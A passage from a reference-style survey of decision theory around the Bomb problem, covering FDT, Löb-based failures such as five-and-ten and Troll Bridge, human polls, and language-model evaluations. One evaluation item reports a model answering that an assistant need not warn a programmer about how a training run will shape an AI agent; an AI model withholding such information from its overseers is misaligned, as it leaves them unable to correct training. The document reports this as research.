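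Doubts about the story weaken this inference. Let δ again be the probability that Left contains a bomb regardless of what the agent would choose. After seeing the bomb, the agent's probability of taking Left is about one in a million if δ is one in a billion, 9% if δ is 1 in 10,000, and 91% if δ is 1 in 100. In the last case, the agent should conclude that the story is probably false and that it was right about itself. But at the two larger values of δ, FDT recommends Right, so an agent that follows FDT would have no reason to expect to take Left.

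### Is there anything left to decide?

Heighn accepts that the bomb's presence implies what the agent will choose. He says that Left is the correct decision, but that if he faced the bomb, he would take Right. This is because the predictor's model of him must already have chosen Right, and he must choose the same, just as two calculators must give the same answer to 2 + 2. He calls taking Right a logical consequence, not really a decision.

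His opponent replied that the only question is which box to take on seeing a bomb, and that both of them had now answered "Right". Calling Left correct seems to mean little if the person saying so would take Right. Heighn conceded that if the prediction counts as fixed, not much of a decision problem remains. He prefers to treat the agent as free to choose, and then his argument that the agent decides twice supports Left.

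Nate Soares gives a more general answer in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers developed FDT. He argues that every deterministic procedure will perform only one of the acts it considers, so it has to consider acts that are logically impossible. If this meant the procedure had nothing to decide, no deterministic agent would ever decide anything.

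Soares argues that a procedure has power over the world because it can make bad outcomes inconsistent with its own workings: "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". A predictor who imagines the agent facing a bomb doesn't yet know whether that scene can really happen. If she is perfect and the agent would take Left in that scene, it can't happen, so she plants no bomb.

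This explains how Left can be a real option, but it doesn't support Heighn's statement that he would take Right. The simulated agent also sees a bomb, so if Heighn's reasoning leads him to take Right in the real room, it leads his simulation to take Right too, and the predictor plants the bomb. An agent that reasons "there is a bomb, so I am going to take Right, so I will" has a policy of taking Right and pays $100 almost every time. To benefit from a policy of taking Left, an agent has to recognise that it will probably take Right without treating that as a reason to take Right.

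### Imperfect resolve

Many people couldn't be sure of sticking to either policy. Suppose an agent resolves to take Left, but on seeing a bomb it flinches with probability τ and takes Right. The simulated agent also sees a bomb and flinches with the same probability, independently of the real agent. Suppose too that the predictor makes no other errors. The calculation that follows is original to this reference.

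| Simulated agent | Real agent | Probability | Probability if τ is 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds firm | Finds Left empty | 1 − τ | 90% | Takes Left for free |
| Flinches | Flinches | τ² | 1% | Pays $100 |
| Flinches | Holds firm | τ(1 − τ) | 9% | Dies |

The agent dies if its simulation departs from the theory's recommendation but the agent follows it. If V, the cost of dying, is $10 million, the expected cost is τ(1 − τ) × $10,000,000 + τ² × $100.

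| Probability of flinching (τ) | Chance of death | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | just under $100 |
| 1% | 0.99% | $99,000 |
| 10% | 9% | $900,001 |
| 50% | 25% | $2,500,025 |
| 99% | 0.99% | $99,098 |
| 100% | 0 | $100 |

A weak commitment to Left is worse than a firm policy of taking either box. Resolving to take Left is better than a firm policy of taking Right only if τ is below 100 / (V − 100), or about 1 in 100,000. Someone who strongly favours Right but has a 1% chance of taking Left out of bravado is as likely to die as someone who resolves to take Left but has a 1% chance of flinching.

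The independence assumption resembles the formal model in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). In that model, the agent chooses a policy that can involve chance. Each "dependant", such as a predictor's model of the agent, has a policy that is a fixed function of the agent's policy, and it draws its acts from its own policy.

However, if an agent flinches independently of its simulation, the predictor can't have the error rate in MacAskill's story. The agent and its simulation make different choices with probability 2τ(1 − τ), which is 18% when τ is 10%, while the error rate in the story is 1 in 10²⁴. To be that accurate about an agent that flinches, the predictor must foresee the flinch itself, perhaps by simulating the nerves that cause it. The simulated and real agents then almost always flinch together, so the agent has a 10% chance of paying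 $100 and almost no chance of dying. Its expected cost is $10, which makes resolving to take Left better even for an agent that sometimes flinches.

Resolving to take Left can be worse than a firm policy of taking Right even if the predictor foresees most of the agent's flinches. Suppose the agent and its simulation each flinch with probability τ. The agent repeats the simulation's response with probability c and otherwise responds independently. The chance of death is then (1 − c) × τ(1 − τ). If τ is 10%, resolving to take Left is better only if c is above 99.99%.

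Weak resolve does much less harm in Parfit's hitchhiker than in Bomb, where a weak resolution to take Left is much worse than none. Suppose the agent resolves to pay but has a 10% chance of refusing once it is in the city, and the driver decides by running a simulation with the same independent 10% chance. The agent dies in the desert 10% of the time, at an expected cost of about $1 million. A firm policy of refusing would cost $10 million, so even a weak resolution to pay is much better than none.

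### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that uses a prediction of its own act as a reason for that act can choose badly even when no predictor is involved. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that cares only about money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent should take the $10.

The agent is embedded, meaning it is a physical part of the world it reasons about. That world includes its own code, so it may be able to work out what it will do. If it becomes certain that it will take the $10, it can't calculate the expected payoff given that it takes the $5, because it would have to divide by the probability of that act, which is zero.

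An agent that reasons by formal proof has a worse problem, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent is going to take the $5, then "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" are both true.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. With a long enough search, the agent takes the $5, even though this procedure looks sensible.

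The explanation depends on Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states it for Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about computer programs. Writing □φ for "φ is provable in PA", the theorem is

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

If PA can prove the implication "if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true," then PA can already prove φ. PA therefore can't prove this implication for every φ, only for those it can prove anyway.

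Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since $5 is more than $0, its code makes it take the $5.
3. The first half of P is true, because taking the $5 yields $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by studying its own code.
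5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that the $10 is worth nothing, but that claim is "true" only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because every step of the proof is valid.

The result depends on the agent's code, which acts on proofs that favour the $5 and treats the $10 as a default. An agent that instead looked for any proof about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, would take the $10 here, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short and don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent may find a spurious proof before a genuine one.

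Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length and applies it to DupocBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. If the limit is large enough, two copies of DupocBot both find such a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Their cooperation relies on the same kind of self-reference that makes an agent give up $5.

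People don't seem to have this difficulty. Someone who knows they will take the $10 and asks what would happen if they took the $5 might think something odd, like "I'd have to be blind!", but they still see that $5 is less than $10. A formal agent that takes the $5 can have similarly absurd expectations about taking the $10, and these keep it from correcting its mistake.

FDT's logical counterfactuals have to exclude spurious reasoning. Otherwise, an agent that could prove that it would take Right in Bomb could also prove that taking Left would save it, or that taking Left would destroy the universe.

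### Troll Bridge

One remedy is the "chicken rule", which makes an agent perform any act that it proves it won't perform. If the agent's logic is consistent, it can never prove that it won't take the $10, because that proof would make it take the $10. The spurious proof fails because it requires the agent to prove beforehand which bill it will refuse.

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem that this remedy does not solve. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth +10, being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10, and wading through the stream is worth 0.

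In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe PA is consistent, in which case the bridge is safe. The agent looks for proofs of what each act would yield and chooses the act with the highest proven value. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose C is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
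2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields +10 or 0.
3. PA can verify that the agent crosses, so it now proves that the agent gets −10 and also that it gets +10 or 0. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent really does get −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true, and PA can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.
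7. The agent finds the proof. It can also prove that the stream yields 0, so it doesn't cross.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. The agent should be unsure, since it doesn't know whether PA is consistent. He doesn't object to the agent's choice here. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs could never have proved that the bridge was safe.

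In a second version, the agent can take risks. It assigns probabilities, giving 0 to anything that logic refutes. If it gives either act, crossing or not crossing, a probability of 0, it takes that act. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected value, and in a tie it stays off the bridge. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0.

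Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and that it crosses. Crossing can't have looked better, since −10 is less than 0, so the agent must have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of 0. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that crossing yields −10, and it wades through the stream instead.

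This is an outright mistake. An agent that weighed the risk would cross whenever it thought the bridge was more than 50% likely to be safe. If the explosion's utility were only −0.000001, it would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. Demski's agent refuses even then, because it gives the explosion a probability of 1. Unlike the recommendation in Bomb, its refusal doesn't depend on how large or how likely the loss is.

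One reader thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent. Demski agrees that this isn't obviously wrong for the agent that relies only on proofs, but he thinks the second agent's reasoning is circular. He compares it to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. A player should work out a move's consequences before deciding that only a poor player would make it.

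Demski also sees a resemblance to EDT's trouble with the smoking lesion, and calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The agent at the bridge avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence that its own logic was broken. In both cases, the agent evaluates an act by adding it to what it knows, as if it had observed itself performing the act.

Another reader objected that a real agent can prove only finitely many things, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski thinks the argument still works if the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. The bounded version of the theorem makes his reply more plausible, but doesn't by itself show that any particular limited agent would refuse to cross.

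### Doubt, exploration and barriers

No machine can be sure that its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this small uncertainty often doesn't solve these problems. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. And if the agent thinks it would perform some act only because of a hardware fault, it will judge the act by the consequences of a fault.

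In the MIRI exchange, Soares describes an agent that can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what it normally would, and it will then need a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent knows that it will take the $100 only if a ray strikes it. Under EDT, taking the $100 means a net loss of $900, so EDT recommends the $1. An EDT agent therefore makes its belief about itself true by acting on it. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100, which shows that the supposed fact about it was false.

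Another remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent sometimes try each act at random, at times it can't predict. An agent that occasionally takes the $10 will learn that doing so yields $10. But what an agent learns from a random act may not apply when it performs the same act as a settled habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. She might overlook a small chance of random theft, but she wouldn't hire an agent that stole whenever it would profit. After a single successful random theft, the agent would wrongly conclude that a habit of stealing would be profitable.

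Random exploration doesn't get an agent across Troll Bridge either. The troll counts exploration as a dumb reason to cross and blows up the bridge. Demski describes an exploring agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. This agent may cross safely many times, earning +10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it discovers the proof and stops crossing.

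Exploration has a more basic drawback when options are catastrophic, because an agent that tries the box with the bomb dies before it can use what it learned. If the agent usually takes Right but tries Left 1% of the time, and its simulation explores independently, the agent has a 0.99% chance of dying, as in the calculation for imperfect resolve.

A third approach, described by a commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, is to leave the agent's source code out of the proof system's axioms. The system then can't show that finding a certain proof would make the agent take the $5, so it can't construct the spurious proof. The commenter points out that this works by restoring a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. In Newcomb-like problems, however, the agent has to recognise that the predictor is modelling its decision procedure, which is hard if its reasoning must leave that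 procedure out.

Demski faces a dilemma because the chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but agents that use it fail at Troll Bridge. He suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals might solve both problems, though some versions of Troll Bridge defeat particular accounts. It is also possible that Troll Bridge is too hard and that any agent reasoning this way will be vulnerable to it.

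### Agents that model themselves

Recent research has tried to build self-knowledge into the agent from the start. This work usually begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and plans the best response. No computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version that predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence.

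They prove that this version can fail to learn a very simple world that just repeats each of the agent's acts back to it. The failure occurs if an adversary chooses the acts, and they don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause it. If they rescale the agent's probabilities to add up to 1, the agent does learn worlds that don't involve chance.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. It sometimes answers at random, which prevents paradoxes. An agent with such an oracle can include itself and other agents like it in its model of the world. The approach also suggests an algorithm that could approximate the agent. But the agent itself has unlimited computing power, so it isn't a model of an agent that has to limit how much it computes.

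*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also describes an agent that is part of the world it models and treats its own actions as evidence about its surroundings. Its reasoning is similar to EDT's, so it should take Right once it has seen a bomb in Left.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, have built an agent that is closer to UDT. It can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. Each hypothesis assigns a policy the value

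λ × E[return] + b

where λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some possibilities, an ordinary Bayesian agent discards them. This agent instead adds their expected return to b. The possibilities in which Left was empty could therefore still count after the agent had seen a bomb.

The agent chooses the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but the program handles only problems with a single, unchanging situation, so it can't yet be used to test the agent on a visible bomb. The agent's caution might also change its choice. If one of its hypotheses were that the bomb is there whatever the agent would do, the worst case for a policy of taking Left would be death, and the agent would choose Right.

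### Policies an agent cannot carry out

A theory can recommend only what an agent is able to do. Pragmatic FDT makes this explicit by limiting the options to policies the agent can implement. UDT needs the same restriction because it recommends whatever policy would have seemed best beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation it might face. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and keeps encountering possibilities it hadn't thought of, so it can't have chosen a response to all of them.

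An agent may also change before the time comes to act, and a policy of taking Left is useful only if the agent still has it when it sees the bomb. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work looked at agents that had to prove their acts met certain criteria, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Demski and colleagues instead consider agents that maximise expected utility, and sketch results for several versions of UDT.

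Soares accepts that the correct decision theory may demand more willpower than some people have, just as the correct moral theory might. He believes he could follow FDT himself and leave the extra $1,000 behind in the transparent-box problem. He compares this to keeping a New Year's resolution. Someone who breaks a diet today can expect their future selves to reason the same way and break it too, so they have a reason to stick to it now. But giving up dessert or $1,000 takes much less willpower than choosing to burn to death.

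The difference between following a theory and trying to follow it also affects how we should score theories. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes measuring a theory's performance under an imagined intervention that enforces it across a population, perhaps through education. If everyone takes Left, almost nobody dies in Bomb. If education instead gives each person a 90% chance of taking Left, and each person's simulation independently has the same chance, 9% of people die because their simulation takes Right and they take Left. A policy of taking Right would have cost each person $100.

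The requirement can also be too lenient. An agent might excuse itself from any difficult policy by predicting that it won't follow through. The agent in the five-and-ten problem could say that it "can't" take the $10, since it has proved that it will take the $5. But its hand would pick up the $10 if its procedure selected that act, so the act is available. An act is unavailable only if the agent's body wouldn't perform it even if the agent's procedure selected it.

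In Bomb, someone who takes Right because their reasoning favours it could have taken Left. But someone whose hand would pull back from the bomb 1% of the time, however firmly they had decided to take Left, can't carry out that policy reliably. Unless the predictor can foresee those flinches, even FDT should recommend taking Right.

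## What people and language models choose

Nearly all the evidence on how people behave in Newcomb-like problems, and on how well anyone can predict them, comes from the original problem, where the worst outcome is an empty box. This evidence is still relevant to Bomb, because anyone who would follow the best policy and take Left should also one-box. But not every one-boxer would take Left, since an EDT agent one-boxes but takes Right once it sees the bomb. The share of people who one-box is therefore a rough upper limit on the share who might take Left.

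### Polls and laboratory studies

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, David Bourget and David Chalmers found more support for two-boxing than for one-boxing. When the *Guardian* put the problem to its readers in 2016, a small majority chose one box. Johnson (2025) quotes both results in *Newcomb's Paradox*. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews older studies of the general public and adds two new experiments.

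| Who chose | Number | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| *Guardian* readers, 2016 | 31,854 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | about 1,070 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Non-philosophers, first experiment | 99 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
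| Non-philosophers, second experiment | 92 | 33.7% | 66.3% |

About 30% of the philosophers were undecided, didn't know the problem well enough or held some other view. Readers of both publications chose whether to respond, and *Scientific American* readers had just read an argument for each side.

Shafir and Tversky used a version of Newcomb's problem in which a fictitious computer program made its prediction from an existing database. They wanted to rule out the idea that a choice could change the earlier prediction. Of their 40 participants, 26 still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could affect the contents of the box, though they wouldn't endorse that belief if asked.

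The two newer experiments used a game show scenario. The host offers you $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether you will take it, and if it predicted that you would refuse, the show has paid $1 million into your bank account. The machine has made 2 million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing.

Most people in the first experiment refused the money, and most people in the second took it. Unlike the first, the second experiment explained that the machine collects information about contestants before the show, tested participants on all four possible outcomes rather than only the two in which the machine is right, and recruited from a different website. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes the different results mainly to the extra questions, which made people think about what happens when the machine is wrong. That is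 plausible, but the design can't separate the effects of the three changes. Each experiment also excluded more than 70% of the people who took part, mostly because they had failed checks on attention and understanding, so the percentages describe a minority selected largely for passing those checks.

Most of the two-boxers in the second experiment had not worked out causal decision theory (CDT) for themselves. Defenders of CDT distinguish what you should choose from what you would be glad to learn you had chosen. A two-boxer who grasped this distinction would take the $1,000. But if they woke the next day with no memory of the show, they would hope to learn that they had refused it, because they would then almost certainly be a millionaire. Only 5 of the 61 two-boxers gave that answer. Two-boxers were also no more likely than one-boxers to prefer that pleasures lie in the future and pains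 in the past, a preference that might have explained a tendency to disregard a prediction already made.

By Laplace's rule of succession, a machine with 2 million successes and no failures has an error rate of about 1 in 2 million. If such a machine made the prediction in Bomb, a policy of taking Left would have an expected cost of $5, and FDT would recommend it. Yet two thirds of the people in the second experiment wouldn't give up $1,000 based on the machine's record, even with $1 million at stake. If thinking about the predictor's mistakes makes people two-box, it should push them even more strongly toward taking Right in Bomb, because anyone who sees the bomb and intends to take Left can see that the predictor made a mistake. Probably very few people would take Left. But this is an extrapolation from choices about imaginary money. The participants received $1 or $1.50 for their time,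 regardless of their answers.

### How accurate a real predictor has been

Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded participants' computer mouse movements while they read the explanation of the task and while they decided. The researchers used these movements to predict, with 73% accuracy, what participants would choose before they chose. How consistent the movements were before and during the decision also interacted with response time, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants were wavering between the two options.

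In the original Newcomb problem, a predictor with 73% accuracy is reliable enough to give one-boxing the higher expected payoff. One-boxing would have an expected payoff of $730,000, and two-boxing $271,000. The cases with a severe penalty differ sharply from one another.

| Case | Policy that FDT favours against a very good predictor | Its expected cost at 73% accuracy | Expected cost of the alternative |
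|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay the driver | $2,700,730 | $7,300,000 |
| Ransomware | Refuse to pay | $13,500,000 | $730,000 |
| Bomb | Take Left | $2,700,000 | $73 |

Suppose the predictor in each problem were as accurate as the experimenters who read mouse movements, and so wrong about 27% of the time. The hitchhiker would have good reason to pay the driver who reads his face. The emperor's captive should plan to stand still, which would give him a 73% chance of survival instead of 45%. But taking Left would not be justified, because that requires a predictor who errs less than once in 100,000 cases.

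Even the 73% figure may overstate how well the method predicts individual choices, depending on how many participants chose each option. In the first game-show experiment, someone who guessed "one box" for everyone would have been right 84.8% of the time. Such a predictor would put the million in every account without distinguishing between participants, so two-boxers would collect $1,001,000.

The same trick would be deadly in Bomb. Suppose only one person in a million would take Left on seeing a bomb. A predictor who plants a bomb for everyone is then 99.9999% accurate, and everyone with a policy of taking Left dies. High overall accuracy therefore can't justify that policy. The agent needs to know how often the predictor is wrong about people who would take Left, and if such people are rare, even a long record may contain hardly any of them.

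### Language models that know the theories

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models, now called DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version has 537 multiple-choice questions, of which 407 test competence and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 test preferences, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and no answer counts as correct. The division matters because a model might take both boxes out of conviction or because it misunderstood the problem.

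*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the competence questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. The questions therefore leave little room to measure further gains in competence.

In the 2024 results, more capable models were more likely to one-box. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, quote a similar finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, where greater capability was associated with attitudes more favourable to EDT.

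A model's sympathy for EDT is weak evidence of what it would do in Bomb, where CDT and EDT both recommend Right. The informative questions are those on which EDT and FDT disagree because EDT updates on what the agent has seen. Cooper reviewed the preference questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. After she set aside some that she considered confounded, 17 remained, and only 2 of them involved this disagreement. In 13, EDT and FDT give the same answer, so Opus 4.7's departures from EDT were also departures from FDT.

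*Opus 4.7 Part 1* includes a confounded question. In it, an assistant is checking a program that will train an AI agent and notices that the training will make the agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, although someone could easily answer "No" without accepting CDT.

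### One-boxing when the prize shrinks

Informal tests also find widespread one-boxing. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found it in each model tried, though its author's pilot results suggested that models were less likely to cooperate with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) repeated the test with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven one-boxed. All the models that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT and some versions of EDT.

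Answers from seven models are not seven independent opinions, because the models may well have learned from the same discussions. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views Do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher Freeborn gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers survey and found that they often agree on questions that divide philosophers.

The 2026 test then cut the prize in box B from $1 million to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing, Qwen declined to give a personal answer, and the other four stayed with one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing now has an expected payoff of about $991 under EDT and FDT, and two-boxing about $1,010. One-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than roughly 99.95% of the time. Grok and DeepSeek both calculated these figures, but Grok still took one box.

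With those figures, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes, so Grok's answer was a mistake, although the post suggests it was the more principled of the two. The mistake costs only about $19. Taking Left in Bomb against an equally accurate predictor would be a far worse mistake.

These were single conversations, with prompts that asked for the model's "personal" answer, and the author warns that the wording may have affected the results. Of these tests of Newcomb's problem, they come closest to varying the stakes, but they vary a prize rather than a penalty.

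### Playing against a similar model

In a more systematic experiment, Kundu and colleagues put nine models in a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten decisions from each model at each similarity level.

Six models always defected against a player described as 0% similar and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose more or less at random. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

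The players don't appear to cooperate out of kindness. Another model searched their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification and found that concern for the player's own payoff was common throughout, while concern for joint welfare was mostly absent. Arguments that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more frequent as the similarity score rose. These written reasons may not be the real ones. Gemini and Claude also cooperated on weak evidence, responding to similarity scores that were random noise.

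To explain the pattern, Kundu and colleagues propose a rule. Let b be the similarity, understood as the probability that the other player will switch if you do. Suppose that both players are about to defect. Let P be your payoff if both defect, R your payoff if both cooperate, and S your payoff if you cooperate alone. Switching to cooperation is worth b × R + (1 − b) × S, so it is better than defecting when

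b > (P − S) / (R − S)

If this game had the stakes of Bomb, each player would pay $100 if both defected and nothing if both cooperated. A player who cooperated alone would die, which counts as a $10 million loss. The rule would then recommend switching only if b were above 99.999%, the accuracy that FDT requires for taking Left. To follow the rule, models that cooperate at 80% similarity in an ordinary game would have to be much more cautious.

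Kundu and colleagues found that language models' choices changed fairly predictably with the payoffs, and fitted the rule better when the models reasoned for longer. This might also hold when the worst loss is thousands of times larger than any other payoff, but nobody has shown that it does.

### What has not been tested

We found no serious study that gives people or language models the Bomb problem, varies a penalty up to death, or limits thinking time, though one may well exist. Kundu and colleagues came closest to setting a time limit when they changed a model's reasoning effort.

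Bomb appears in *VDT*, a joke post that proposes "Vibe Decision Theory", which recommends whatever act Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates as having the best vibes. The post claims that, after some prompt changes to stop it being silly, the model gave the reasonable answer to every dilemma on a list that included Bomb. Readers disagreed about what the reasonable answer to Bomb was. One thought we should probably want AI systems to take Left, and another asked why, since paying $100 is better than dying.

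A model's answer to any of these questions is also only a statement about a hypothetical choice. Kundu and colleagues' models did have to make a move in a game, but the payoffs were numbers that need not have mattered to them. As with people, a model's stated choice is weak evidence of what it would do if the loss were real.

In one respect, though, language models suit these problems better than people do. A commenter on *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* points out that a model always gives the same output for the same input if its random numbers are fixed. A predictor with an exact copy of the model, its instructions and those numbers could predict even its mistakes. The post's author replied that models normally run with some randomness. Without the random numbers, a copy is a much worse predictor. Two independent runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80% similarity would agree only 58%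 of the time.

Ten identical answers don't establish a firm policy either. A model that departs from its usual choice one time in ten will give ten identical answers in a row about 35% of the time. If the predictor can't foresee these lapses, resolving to take Left makes sense only when they happen less than once in 100,000 runs. To be 95% confident of that, a researcher would need about 300,000 runs without a lapse.

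## Choosing when unsure which theory is right

The calculations so far apply one theory at a time, but many people who have followed the arguments over Bomb will not be certain of any theory. If they simply follow the one they think most likely, they ignore how much is at stake under each theory. In Bomb, the stakes are $100 under one theory and a life under another.

### Nozick's weights

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick observed that people change their choice in Newcomb's problem when the sums of money change. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that someone with absolute confidence in dominance reasoning would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only $1, while someone with absolute confidence in EDT would leave the transparent box behind even if it held close to $1 million. (If the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT recommends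 two-boxing only if the transparent box holds more than $980,000.) Schmidtz and Wright agree with Nozick that nobody should be that confident in either principle.

Nozick proposed choosing the act with the highest "decision value", which is a weighted sum of the act's causal and evidential expected utilities. He thought that both principles had force and that neither was adequate alone, so the weights don't measure how likely each theory is to be true.

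Decision value also has a third component, symbolic utility, which Nozick explains in his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*. An act can take on some of the value of whatever it stands for, as when people risked death in duels to maintain their honour. An agent that took Left out of loyalty to an old resolution might be acting on this kind of value. But Nozick warned against acts with great symbolic appeal and terrible effects, and said a rational person would look for a less harmful symbol.

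### Weighing by credence and stakes

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, develops the idea differently. His weights are credences, meaning the probabilities that the agent gives to each theory being correct. The agent should choose the act with the highest meta expected value:

MEV(a) = Σ C(D) · V_D(a)

Here C(D) is the agent's credence in theory D, and V_D(a) is the expected value D assigns to act a. A theory therefore has more influence if the agent finds it more likely or if the values it assigns to the options differ more.

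MacAskill supports this with two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box contains a million doses of a life-saving cure if the predictor expected one-boxing. He thinks you should clearly take only the opaque box. CDT recommends taking both, but only to get the gum. In the other version, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains either nothing or a million doses plus a stick of gum. Here he thinks you should clearly take both boxes. Under CDT, doing so saves a million more lives, while under EDT, you lose a stick of gum.

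Suppose an agent faces both problems at once. The cautious choice is to one-box in the gum problem and two-box in the other, although neither CDT nor EDT recommends that combination. Nozick's view implies that the combination is correct and both theories are wrong. MacAskill says that one of the theories may be right about what the agent ought to do, but that the agent should hedge if it doesn't know which. He also objects that Nozick gives no reason for choosing one set of weights over another.

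A fatal version of the smoking lesion problem shows the same effect. The lesion makes people smoke before they are 35 and burst into flames on their 35th birthday, though smoking doesn't cause the fire. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and has a slight urge to smoke. Under CDT she should smoke, but MacAskill thinks she clearly shouldn't. Even a small credence in EDT outweighs such a minor pleasure.

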